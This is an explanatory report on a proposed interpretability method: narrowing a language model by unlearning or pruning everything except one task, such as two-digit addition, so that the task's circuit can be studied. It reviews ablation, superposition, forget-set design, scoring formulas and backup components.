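# Isolating a Task's Circuit in a Language Model by Unlearning Everything Else

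## The proposal and what it assumes

Circuit isolation by unlearning is a proposed method for finding out how a language model performs a particular task. A researcher takes a trained model, makes it forget as much as possible except that task, and studies what is left as the mechanism that performs the task. The proposal belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

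Developers specify how a language model learns, but they don't write the procedures it ends up using to translate French, complete Python or add small numbers. The same weights handle all of these tasks, so anyone looking for the addition procedure finds its parts mixed in with the parts for everything else, and some parts may serve several purposes. Making the model unlearn everything except addition seems to offer a way to isolate that procedure. Whether it works depends on some assumptions about how models organise their abilities.

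### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The transformer uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel: every part of the model reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the final vector at a position is a plain sum:

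x_final = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here x_0 is the token's initial vector, a_1 is the combined output of layer 1's attention heads, m_1 is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and so on up to the last layer, L. Because these contributions add up, the output of a head in layer 2 can reach a neuron in layer 20 without passing through the components in between.

Attention heads move information between positions. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, one half of a head determines which earlier position to read from, and the other determines what to copy from there into the current position. Between these moves, feed-forward blocks (also called MLP blocks) do much of the processing, working on one position at a time. Each block consists of thousands of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers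 in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector back to the stream.

In this report, a component is any part of a model that a researcher can remove or change as a unit, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a connection between two of them. The choice of unit matters because it greatly changes the number of components. The models that Li and Subramani studied, which have one to four billion parameters, contain at most 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but hundreds of thousands of neurons.

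### Circuits and ablation

A language model can be treated as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the routes by which one component feeds another. A circuit is a small part of that graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The task circuit is the set of components and connections that computes a given task in the original model. Most of the problems discussed later come from the requirement that the circuit be the one that computes the task in the original model.

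Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an unusually clean example from a small model that they trained at OpenAI on Python code. A string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. In the first layer of their model, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers up, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, where it decides the prediction. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. (The model is unusual too: its training forced most of its weights to be zero.)

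Researchers test whether a component matters for a task by ablating it, which means switching it off and observing what happens. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes this as simulating the model with the component disabled. Some researchers set the component's output to zero. Others, including Gao and colleagues, freeze it at its average over ordinary text, so that the rest of the network receives a typical value rather than an unusual one. Pruning is the same operation made permanent.

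Ablation supports two different claims about a proposed circuit. If the task survives when everything outside the circuit goes, the circuit is sufficient. If the task collapses when the circuit goes and the rest stays, the circuit is necessary. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on theirs and it passed both. But a collapse on its own proves little, since removing any large piece of a network will hurt it. Li and Subramani therefore compare each ablation with the ablation of a random set of other components, equal in number and in kind, and define

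necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

which is above zero only if losing the circuit does more damage than losing the same amount of something else.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties that researchers usually check in a finished circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces what the whole network does, minimality is whether the circuit needs all its nodes, and completeness is whether it includes everything that matters for the task. This report needs a slightly stronger sense of faithfulness, which covers the model's behaviour both when it runs undisturbed and when someone interferes with its parts.

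### Unlearning, and its reversal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps others. Sharkey and colleagues write that the term first referred to removing the influence of particular data points from a model, but now covers removing whole areas of knowledge, such as how to make bioweapons. Unlearning requires two datasets, a forget set that captures what the model must lose and a retain set that captures what it must keep. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025), which deals with removing one skill while keeping another, writes these as D_forget and D_retain.

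In ordinary unlearning, the forget set is narrow and the retain set represents everything else. The proposal swaps these roles, so the retain set covers a single task and the forget set is a sample representing everything else the model can do. The result is a narrowed model. A researcher can produce it by removing components, as *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) does with selective pruning, by training the other abilities away, or both.

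The swap also changes what counts as success. Someone who removes bioweapons knowledge from a chatbot wants that knowledge gone, and can accept some reorganization in the rest of the model as long as the chatbot still works. Someone who wants to study what remains can't accept that reorganization, because they would no longer be studying the mechanism the original model used.

The idea has two main sources, neither chiefly concerned with isolating circuits. In December 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that a model for high-stakes use should know what its application requires and little more, and called cutting a model down to that "scoping". Casper distinguished active scoping, which removes a blacklist of specific abilities, from passive scoping, which works from a whitelist and makes the model incapable of anything except its intended task. The attraction of passive scoping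 was that it could protect against failures nobody had foreseen. Isolating a circuit shares the aim of passive scoping, but once a researcher writes down a forget set, the methods of active scoping can be used too.

The second source is *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), in which Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark pruned a toy network and a language model to try to extract small specialised systems from large general ones. Their closing discussion connects this work to interpretability. They write that a network's computation over all its data may be very complex, but they hope that its computation on any particular task reduces to something less complex, which might be a readable circuit, a simple program, or just a much smaller network. Extracting a task's circuit should be possible in principle if current models are general because they contain many separate, task-specific circuits,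 but there may be no such circuit to extract if their generality comes from a single unified algorithm.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind the method runs as follows.

1. The task has its own machinery in the original model.
2. Unlearning removes the other machinery.
3. Unlearning leaves the task's machinery as it was.
4. So what remains is the task circuit.

The conclusion, 4, follows from the three premises above it, but premises 2 and 3 conflict when some components serve both the chosen task and others. Premise 2, taken strictly, requires removing those components, and premise 3 requires keeping them. Weakening premise 2, so that unlearning removes only the components the task does not use, resolves the conflict. That is a sensible goal, but the narrowed model may then keep some abilities beyond the chosen task. For example, a model narrowed to three-digit addition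 will presumably still add single digits, and a better unlearning method should not be expected to prevent this. Leftover abilities can therefore mean either that the unlearning failed or that the task really does depend on the same components as its neighbours. This dependence is called entanglement, the degree to which two tasks rely on the same components, so that removing one task damages the other.

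#### Premise 1: separate machinery

There is a general reason to expect entanglement. Sharkey and colleagues review many findings that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and that attention heads are too. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for very many more that are nearly at right angles. If each feature is active only occasionally, the network can give every feature one of these nearly separate directions with only a little interference. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, and a single neuron helps represent many features.

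Michaud and colleagues point out that narrowing a model would be trivial if each skill had its own set of neurons, because one could just delete the neurons for the unwanted skills. Under superposition, however, deleting a neuron damages many skills at once. Premise 1 could still hold, because the task might have its own machinery, made of directions in the vector space or patterns in the weights that do not line up with neurons or heads. But that machinery may not be a set of parts one can remove.

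The evidence on premise 1 comes from the original model, before any unlearning. Li and Subramani provide the most direct test. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every component by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top tenth. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the units, and once with single neurons.

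The circuits made of large units were stable but barely task-specific. Under the main scoring method, the typical example drew 88.6% of its components from the common circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. A second scoring method put the gap at 5.4 points. The circuits made of neurons were more task-specific, but they varied from one example to the next. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but the typical example drew only 3.9% of its neurons from the common set. Premise 1 needs a mechanism that is both stable and specific, and neither the large units nor the neurons provided one. Preliminary results from the same work suggest that using features as the units does not solve the problem either.

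They also measured the overlap between circuits, which is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For circuits of heads and blocks, applying the two scoring methods to the same task gave an average overlap of 0.23, while applying the main method to two different tasks gave 0.56. So a good part of what a circuit looks like comes from the method used to find it. I would be surprised if pruning avoided this problem, since it has to rank components by much the same kind of score. Someone could still take the result as an argument for unlearning, which at least produces a model one can run and test.

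Two further results add to the doubt. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also measures overlap by running the circuit found for one task on another task's inputs and checking how well it reproduces the full model's behavior there. Two circuits can share few edges and still perform each other's tasks, so low edge overlap does not establish that the tasks are separate. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. Across 136 pairs of variants, in three models, circuits found on one variant often failed on the other, so what a researcher calls one task may involve several mechanisms.

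The premise that a task has its own machinery holds up better in models trained to be sparse. Gao and colleagues compared their sparse models with ordinary ones that predicted text equally well, and the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The degree to which a task has its own machinery therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and ordinary training does little to encourage it.

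#### Premise 2: removal of the rest

A narrowed model that fails at French may still have knowledge of French in its weights, in which case the ability has been suppressed rather than removed. *Dissecting Language Models* makes this point about the feedback training that teaches chatbots to refuse requests, since users can still get at the knowledge with the right prompt. Sondej and Yang (2025) go further in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* and write that current unlearning methods consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge.

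Poor scores on the forget set are therefore weak evidence for premise 2. A relearning test gives better evidence. A researcher briefly retrains the model on part of what it was meant to forget and checks whether the rest returns too. If it does, the old machinery was probably still there, and anyone who treats the whole narrowed model as the task's circuit would wrongly include much of the hidden machinery for French.

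#### Premise 3: an undisturbed remainder

Good performance on the retained task is equally weak evidence for premise 3, because different mechanisms can give the same answers. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, whereas a person might carry digits. A list of correct sums would not show which procedure produced it. A narrowed model could score perfectly on addition with a procedure that the original never used.

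The evidence has to come from comparing the two models' internals. The comparison should test whether the same components carry out the task in both models, and whether ablating a given head or changing its output shifts their answers in the same way. Matching responses to these interventions are much less likely to be accidental than matching answers.

Sondej and Yang attribute the failures of unlearning to updates that change overly general representations, which the unwanted facts share with much else. Their remedy is to identify these common representations and leave them out of the update, so that only what is specific to the unwanted facts changes. That works for a narrow set of facts, but it is much less clear what the update should spare when the target is everything except one task, because the task shares the common representations with the target.

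On the other side, Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which further training improved a model's abilities mainly by strengthening circuits it already had. If that holds here, a short period of training on the task should restore the old mechanism more often than it builds a new one. But those models were intact when the training began, whereas heavy pruning removes some of the parts the old mechanism used. Pruning is also usually followed by recovery training, a short period of further training on the task to regain lost performance, which rewards any procedure that gets the answers right.

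## Deciding what counts as the task and what counts as everything else

Before removing anything, a researcher has to choose examples of the task, choose examples of everything else (the forget set), and decide how much worse the model may get at the task. These choices determine much of the result, because a different forget set or a looser tolerance can leave different components, which the researcher would then call the task's circuit.

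### A sample that stands for everything else

Nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do, so the forget set can only be a sample of "everything else". The method relies on unlearning that sample to also remove the other abilities it represents.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested whether forgetting spreads in this way. They took 21 multiple-choice tasks, cut each question down to two options, and trained Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, to do each task well. Then they continued training on the same questions with the answers chosen at random. A model that had forgotten the task would score about 50% on new questions, so they defined

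forget ratio = (accuracy after learning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after learning − 1/2)

which is 1 for complete forgetting and 0 for none.

In every task the model learned to give near-random answers to the questions it had trained on, but the effect on new questions varied. On RTE and CB, two tests of entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), accuracy on new questions fell to 50%. It stayed at 69% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical commonsense, and at 86% on the ARC-Easy science questions. This split between subjects had exceptions. Accuracy stayed at 79% on MultiNLI, a third entailment test, and fell to 50% on the harder ARC-Challenge science questions. The ARC-Challenge result also counts against the guess that harder tasks are harder to forget. The broad pattern held when Zhang and colleagues used a tenth as many examples, when they reversed the answers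 instead of randomising them, and when they switched to two older models. Forgetting carried over to new questions somewhat better on tasks where the model had been less confident to begin with, and where its internal representations of the questions were more alike.

In their cross-task experiments, the drop in performance on a task depended mainly on the task being tested, and much less on which task had supplied the random answers. A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly, but answered entailment questions at random. Performance on many tasks dropped more after training on another task's random answers than after training on their own.

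Researchers cannot reliably predict what a model will forget from the contents of the forget set. The model may retain scientific knowledge even if the set includes a thousand science questions, and it may lose entailment even if the set includes none of it. Researchers therefore have to measure forgetting in each area separately, using questions from outside the forget set, and should include some areas that the set does not cover.

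Later work has not repeated the random-answer experiment exactly, but it has found similar unevenness with other methods. The closest case is *Exclusive Unlearning*, in which Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tried to make models forget everything except medicine or, in other runs, mathematics. This is nearly the proposal under discussion, with a whole domain in place of a single task. Their forget set was text the model itself had generated, because they reasoned that a model's knowledge shows up in what it writes. The table gives their scores for one model, OLMo-2-7B, before and after it was supposed to forget everything but medicine. The last column gives the forget ratio, calculated with each test's own chance level in place of 1/2.

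| Test | Chance | Before | After | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0% | 71.3% | 0.4% | 99% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 44.2% | 23.1% | all |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 25% | 46.2% | 30.1% | 76% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25% | 59.6% | 35.4% | 70% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25% | 76.3% | 47.9% | 55% |
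| PIQA (physical commonsense) | 50% | 77.3% | 64.2% | 48% |

The two tests at the bottom are the same two that resisted forgetting in 2024. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a model can still answer general questions that are close to the retained domain, and many of the still-answered questions they examined concerned health or biology. That may explain ARC-Easy, but it explains PIQA less well and can't explain the 2024 result, where the researchers weren't retaining medicine.

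Differences in test format may also explain part of the spread in the table. GSM8K requires the model to write out the right number, so a model that produces gibberish scores zero regardless of what it still knows. A multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of given options, so it can detect much fainter traces of knowledge and is the better format for checking a narrowed model.

Text generated by the model itself produced stronger forgetting than text from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large mixed collection. But Sasaki and colleagues measured this by how the models handled harmful requests, which reveals little about whether they forgot French or Python. Self-generated text can also include examples of a narrow task the researcher wants to keep. If that task is addition, some of the text will contain sums, and those passages have to be filtered out so that the model isn't trained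 to forget addition while the retain set trains it to remember.

Choosing the forget set more carefully does not remove the problem. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from reciting particular songs and books without affecting others. When they built the forget set by keyword search, the number of target passages that Llama-3.1-8B could recite fell by 29%, but the number of other passages it could recite fell by 51%. When they used the test passages themselves as the forget set, the models could recite almost none of the target passages, but they also lost many others, and some lost general abilities. Throughout their tests, strong suppression of the target came with substantial damage elsewhere, and in circuit isolation that damage can fall on the one task the researcher wants to study.

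Unlearning can therefore remove too little or too much. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) reports that models still answered rephrased versions of questions they had supposedly unlearned. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that forgetting in one language carried over to others in a structured way, while retained knowledge changed little across languages. Components shared between languages would explain some of this spread. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, adjusting neurons to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one language the model was meant to keep, whereas removing English, Spanish or Hindi did much less harm to the others.

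### Abilities the task shares with others

Suppose the task is to add numbers stated in words. The model needs some English to process the question, so including grammar in the forget set may leave it unable to identify the numbers to add. If grammar is in the retain set instead, what remains of the model will include a lot of language processing unrelated to addition.

One approach is to measure how much of their circuits arithmetic and grammar share in the original model. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* covers ten tasks in five models with roughly two to eight billion parameters. The tasks include three-term sums in digits, the same sums in words, writing out a sum in words without solving it, and several tests of grammar and vocabulary. For each task, the researchers ranked the model's connections by their estimated effect on the answer and took the top 2.5%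 as the circuit.

The overlap between circuits, counted in connections, was generally low. To see whether one task's circuit could do another's work, they paired each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as a different sum. They ran the model on the real prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it had on the corrupted one. The cross-task faithfulness of task B's circuit on task A is then

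F(A, B) = (score with B's circuit − score on the corrupted prompt) / (score of the full model − score on the corrupted prompt)

with all scores taken on task A. A value of 1 means that B's circuit does task A as well as the full model does, and 0 means that it does no better than a model that read the corrupted prompt.

In Qwen3-8B, the largest Qwen model the researchers tested, the circuit for sums written in digits scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.53 on sums written in words. The circuit for sums in words scored 0.57 on that second task, which is close enough to give some reason to treat the two formats as one task. The digit circuit scored −0.01 on subject–verb agreement, 0.01 on gendered pronouns and 0.07 on word categories ("roses" are a kind of "flower"). The researchers conclude that arithmetic and language are largely separate.

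The separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuits for those three language tasks scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on sums in digits, more than a third of the arithmetic circuit's score. The circuit for writing out a sum without solving it scored 0.48. The researchers suspect that the fixed 2.5% cutoff had left extra connections in that circuit. Its arithmetic score fell when they instead used the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of the model's performance on writing out sums.

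Addition could depend on grammar even if the score were near zero, because in these tests the connections outside the circuit carry signals from another well-formed arithmetic question. Those signals preserve whatever the two questions have in common, including their English. The method therefore finds the connections that make the difference between one sum and another, and it can miss components that both sums need equally. A narrowed model doesn't receive these outside signals, so deleting the components that process grammar could ruin its ability to solve addition problems written in words, even if the two circuits shared no connections.

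A researcher who wants to keep grammar has to name particular abilities, such as reading the wording of one kind of question, because different grammatical tasks use largely different circuits. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared five tasks about linguistic form, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, with five that use language for something else, such as recalling capitals. Across five models, the median overlap between the circuits for two tasks was 0.11. It was only slightly higher, at 0.15, between two tasks of linguistic form, though circuits for form did perform each other's tasks better than they performed the other five.

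Some shared abilities are simpler tasks that form part of the chosen task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (*Circuit Compositions*, 2025) studied this in a 58-million-parameter model that they trained on ten string-editing operations, including copying a string, repeating it, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and echoing its last symbol. They identified circuits of single neurons and replaced every neuron outside a circuit with its average value. The smallest circuit, for copying, had 13% of the neuron activations, and the largest had 39%.

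The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90% of the time, the echo circuit 83% and the swap circuit 65%, but the copy circuit scored 0% on repeating and echoing and 16% on swapping. So a model narrowed to repeating strings will probably still copy them. Michaud and colleagues built a similar dependence of harder skills on easier ones into the parity networks described later.

Counting shared neurons would not have reliably revealed this relationship. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others, but by their measure only 42% to 57% of it lay inside any one of them. The reverse and swap circuits overlapped more, with 62% of the smaller one inside the larger, yet the reverse circuit swapped correctly only 1% of the time. Two circuits combined can also perform a task that neither does well alone. The repeat circuit echoed correctly 6% of the time and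 the reverse circuit never did, but the two combined succeeded 78% of the time. The abilities a researcher decides to keep may therefore bring others with them, and the only way to find out is to test the narrowed model on those others.

### How much loss to accept

The remaining choice is how much performance on the task the narrowed model may lose. It is better to set this limit before seeing the results than to pick the smallest model that still seems to do the task afterward and call it the circuit.

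*Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) gives a reason to be suspicious of that. Vaintrob writes, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." At one extreme, simple statistics about runs of three or four words account for most of the improvement in prediction between an untrained network and a large Llama model, but hardly anyone would accept those statistics as an explanation of Llama. At the other extreme, an exact explanation would have to cover all the noise that training left in the weights.

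A natural compromise is to explain everything that helps the model predict new text. Vaintrob thinks this still includes too much. If fans have posted a line from an obscure story a few dozen times, it will probably appear in both the training and test text, and a circuit that memorised the line will count as helping to predict new text. Circuits range from ones like this to very general ones, and a researcher has to choose how general a circuit must be to count. The same choice arises on a smaller scale in addition, where a model might calculate most sums but remember 50 + 50. Whether the remembered sum belongs to the addition circuit depends on how precise the researcher wants to be.

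In a follow-up, *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*, Vaintrob suggests degrading a network in a way unrelated to the experiment, then running the experiment on the degraded copy. Experiments that alter a network to bring out some behaviour also damage its general performance, and it is hard to tell whether the researcher has found a real circuit or pushed fragments of several circuits into looking like one. If the intervention does little further damage to the degraded copy and the behaviour still appears, the circuit is more likely to be real.

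The degraded copies could come from training checkpoints or random noise. Vaintrob prefers to draw random weights near the trained ones, using a procedure that mixes training steps with noise and settles at a chosen level of performance. In theory, this first removes whatever takes a lot of information to store but contributes little, such as memorised quotations. The two posts propose this method but report no experiments. Vaintrob also acknowledges that overall prediction error may be the wrong measure of precision, and that circuits will probably blend into one another rather than disappear one at a time.

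Narrowing a model also degrades it, but selectively. Vaintrob's noise tends to spare the most general circuits, many of which unlearning "everything else" would target. The noise therefore can't replace unlearning, but it could help check the results. A researcher could narrow both the original model and a slightly degraded copy, and trust the components that survive in both more than those that survive in only one.

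If a circuit exists only relative to a level of precision, researchers need to choose that level before they look for the circuit. Otherwise they can try several tolerances and keep whichever gives the tidiest result. Hanna and colleagues note that a circuit's faithfulness rises quickly as the first connections are added, but reaches 1 only after many minor ones are included. There is no obvious place to stop. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. Their circuits ranged from 0.71% of the model's connections for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for a question about coloured objects, and these differences in size at least reflect a common standard.

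A model can lose a whole part of the mechanism and still stay within a tolerance set on average accuracy. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. In 4,455 of them, the units add up to nine or less, so nothing carries into the tens. In another 3,285, the units carry, but this doesn't change whether the tens carry. In the remaining 360, such as 47 + 58, the tens digits add up to nine, and the carry from the units raises them to ten, so the tens carry too. A model that failed on all 360 would still get 95.6% of the sums right. It would pass with a tolerance of five points, even though the circuit would be missing the part that passes a carry along. The tolerance therefore has to apply to each group of sums separately.

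### A specification for two-digit addition

A specification for this task might divide the data as follows.

| Group | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set | Sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, in digits, as "47 + 58 =". A quarter held back for testing, drawn evenly from the three carry groups, with 47 + 58 and 58 + 47 on the same side | The model must keep these |
| Forget set | The model's own generated text, plus blocks of English prose, French, Python, factual questions, physical commonsense, science and entailment, with all arithmetic filtered out | The model must lose these |
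| Unseen areas | German, legal questions and music theory, none of them in the forget set | Testing whether forgetting spreads |
| Shared abilities | Reading digits and the signs + and =, keeping track of a digit's place, copying a number, writing out a number | Kept on purpose, so left out of the forget set, but tested |
| Neighbouring tasks | One-digit and three-digit sums, subtraction, the same sums in words | In neither set, only tested |

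English grammar is in the forget set here because the prompt contains no English. If the questions were in words, the grammar needed to read them would have to move to the shared abilities, and what remains after unlearning would be harder to interpret as a circuit for adding.

The thresholds below are illustrative, and another researcher could defend different ones, but they have to be in writing before the narrowing starts.

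- The original model gets at least 98% of the test sums right. If it can't do the task, there may be no mechanism to find.
- The narrowed model loses at most two percentage points overall, and at most five in any of the three carry groups.
- In every area of the forget set, and in every unseen area, the model loses at least 90% of its above-chance accuracy on new multiple-choice questions. The medical model in the earlier table would fail this on four of its six tests.
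- The researcher repeats the narrowing with overall tolerances of five and twenty points, and reports which components survive at all three levels.

The third threshold applies only to the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues could still recover correct answers from the model's internal activations after random-answer training, so a model that passes the threshold still needs a relearning test.

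Neighbouring tasks, such as subtraction, have no threshold to meet. If subtraction survives every attempt that leaves addition intact, the researcher should report that the two tasks may be entangled. Moving subtraction into the forget set after seeing this result would change the research question, so the researcher would need to write a new specification and start again from the original model.

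## Cutting out the components the task does not need

Once the specification is written, the most direct way to narrow the model is to remove components and leave every remaining weight at its trained value. Without retraining, the remaining components can't learn a new procedure for the task, which helps establish premise 3. But they can still behave differently once they lose input from the removed components. The usual procedure has five steps.

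1. Choose the unit of removal, such as neurons, attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks or connections.
2. Score every unit by how much the task depends on it.
3. Remove a small batch of units with the lowest scores.
4. Measure performance again, on the task and on everything else.
5. Score the surviving units afresh and repeat, stopping before the task loses more than the specification allows.

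To remove a neuron, a researcher deletes its incoming and outgoing weights and its bias (a constant added to its input). The same method works for heads and feed-forward blocks. Connections are harder to remove because components are connected only through the shared residual stream. Cutting the connection from one head to another means removing the first head's contribution from the second head's input, while leaving it in the input of every other component that receives it.

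### Scoring a component

Michaud and colleagues score a unit g by removing it and seeing how far the loss on the task moves. The loss is a penalty for bad predictions, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Their ablation score is

s_g = | average over the task data of (L_intact − L_without g) |

They sort the units by this score and prune from the bottom. The score is simple, but each unit needs its own run over the data. When that costs too much, they use an estimate called the attribution score:

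ŝ_g = | Σ (∂L/∂θ_i) × (−θ_i) |

The sum is over all the weights θ_i in the unit. The gradient ∂L/∂θ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and −θ_i is the change in the weight when the researcher sets it to zero. The researcher needs only one gradient calculation for all the units in the model.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate both scores for one neuron. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and m is the margin by which it favours the right one, so the loss is ln(1 + e^−m). The neuron takes an input of 1 from the residual stream and multiplies it by an incoming weight of 2, then by an outgoing weight of 1, which adds 2 to the margin. The rest of the model adds 1, so m is 3.

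- **Ablation score.** The intact loss is ln(1 + e^−3) = 0.049. Without the neuron the margin is 1 and the loss is ln(1 + e^−1) = 0.313. The score is the difference, about 0.26.
- **Attribution score.** At a margin of 3, the loss changes by −0.0474 per unit of margin. The gradient for the incoming weight is −0.0474, and multiplying by −2 gives 0.095. The gradient for the outgoing weight is −0.095, and multiplying by −1 gives 0.095 again. The score is the sum, about 0.19.

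The estimate is too low, and it would be worse still if two errors didn't partly cancel. The formula counts the neuron's effect twice, once through each weight. This happens to every neuron of this simple kind, so it doesn't disturb their ranking. The other error does. The model is already confident, so the loss curve is nearly flat at a margin of 3, and the gradient gives no warning of how steeply the loss rises as the margin shrinks. A neuron that matters a great deal to an answer the model is sure of can therefore get a low attribution score. In the language model that Michaud and colleagues pruned, the two scores correlated only moderately. (They also found that, after recovery training, removing random units worked about as well as removing the lowest-scoring ones.)

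Even the exact ablation score can be misleading, because it averages the changes in loss before taking the absolute value. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.26 on half the sums and lowers it by 0.26 on the other half, the neuron scores zero and is cut in the first batch, although it affects every sum. A researcher following the addition specification could guard against this by scoring each carry group separately and keeping any neuron that scores high in at least one group.

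Taking the absolute value gives a high score to components that make the model worse at a task, so the method keeps them. In addition, for example, removing such a component would lower the loss, but the component is still part of how the original model adds.

### Selective pruning

These scores use only the task data, so the forget set has no say in what goes. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots used both datasets. They also used a cruder measure of importance, namely how active a neuron is, with no reference to the loss. They tried four versions: how often the neuron's activation is above zero, its average absolute size, its root-mean-square size, and its standard deviation. Average absolute size proved the most reliable. The score is then a ratio,

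score(n) = importance of n on the forget set / (importance of n on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The neurons with the highest ratios go first. If a neuron has an average activation of 0.30 on text the model should forget and 0.05 on text it should keep (invented numbers again), its ratio is about 6 and it goes early. A neuron that is equally active on both has a ratio of about 1 and goes much later.

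Most of the experiments compared general text from the Pile with computer code. The models included OPT and Galactica, two families from Meta with up to 6.7 billion parameters. At each of 50 steps, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons, then measured activity again in the remaining ones. When they removed neurons to reduce coding ability in the largest of these OPT models, they could cut its accuracy at predicting code by about 35% with a 5% drop on general text, or by about 80% with a 20% drop.

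Those runs removed one skill and kept the rest, which was called "cripple" in the early experiments in this line of work. Circuit isolation needs the reverse, "focus". Both were tested on OPT and Galactica in the early experiments, and each run was given a separability percentage, calculated from the area under the curve of accuracy on one dataset against accuracy on the other as pruning went on. Zero per cent means that the two accuracies fell together, and 100% means that one disappeared before the other fell at all. For general text against code, the larger models reached about 65–75% and the smaller ones about 45–65%. For Python against code in general, the larger models reached only about 20–35% and the smaller ones about 0–20%.

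The percentage is a rough measure because it mixes accuracies near the original level with accuracies too low for the model to be useful. The Python figures may also be too pessimistic, because the general code dataset contains Python, so the model was supposed to forget and keep some of the same material. Still, the direction of the result is what one would expect from entanglement. It suggests that a task will be hard to isolate from closely related ones, such as addition from subtraction, which are probably closer to each other than Python is to prose.

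The focus procedure was also less predictable. When Pochinkov and Schoots kept code and removed general text, the ranking of their importance measures changed, and some ways of pruning attention did worse than removing neurons at random. This is probably because code contains comments and English names, so the model uses some of the same neurons for code and general text.

A neuron's activity is also a poor guide to how much damage removing it will do. In a trial on Llama 2 7B, two small pruning steps reduced the model's score on a broad exam to 0%. Each step removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that these steps removed a few very active neurons that the model's internal rescaling depends on. An ablation score would have flagged those neurons, because removing them would have sharply increased the loss. A sensible compromise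 for isolating a circuit is to keep every unit with a high ablation score on the task, and to use the activity ratio only to decide the order in which to remove the rest.

### Backup components

Pochinkov and Schoots measured activity again after every step because removing one part of a model can bring another part into use. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate all three, later heads partly compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of this compensation to two heads that normally lower the copied name's score. Without the name movers, there is less copying for these two heads to suppress, so they lower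 the score less.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when one attention layer was ablated, other attention layers compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout could encourage such backups, because it switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them, but it can't be their only cause.

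Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensated, removing the head would lower that score by exactly this amount. So they define

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

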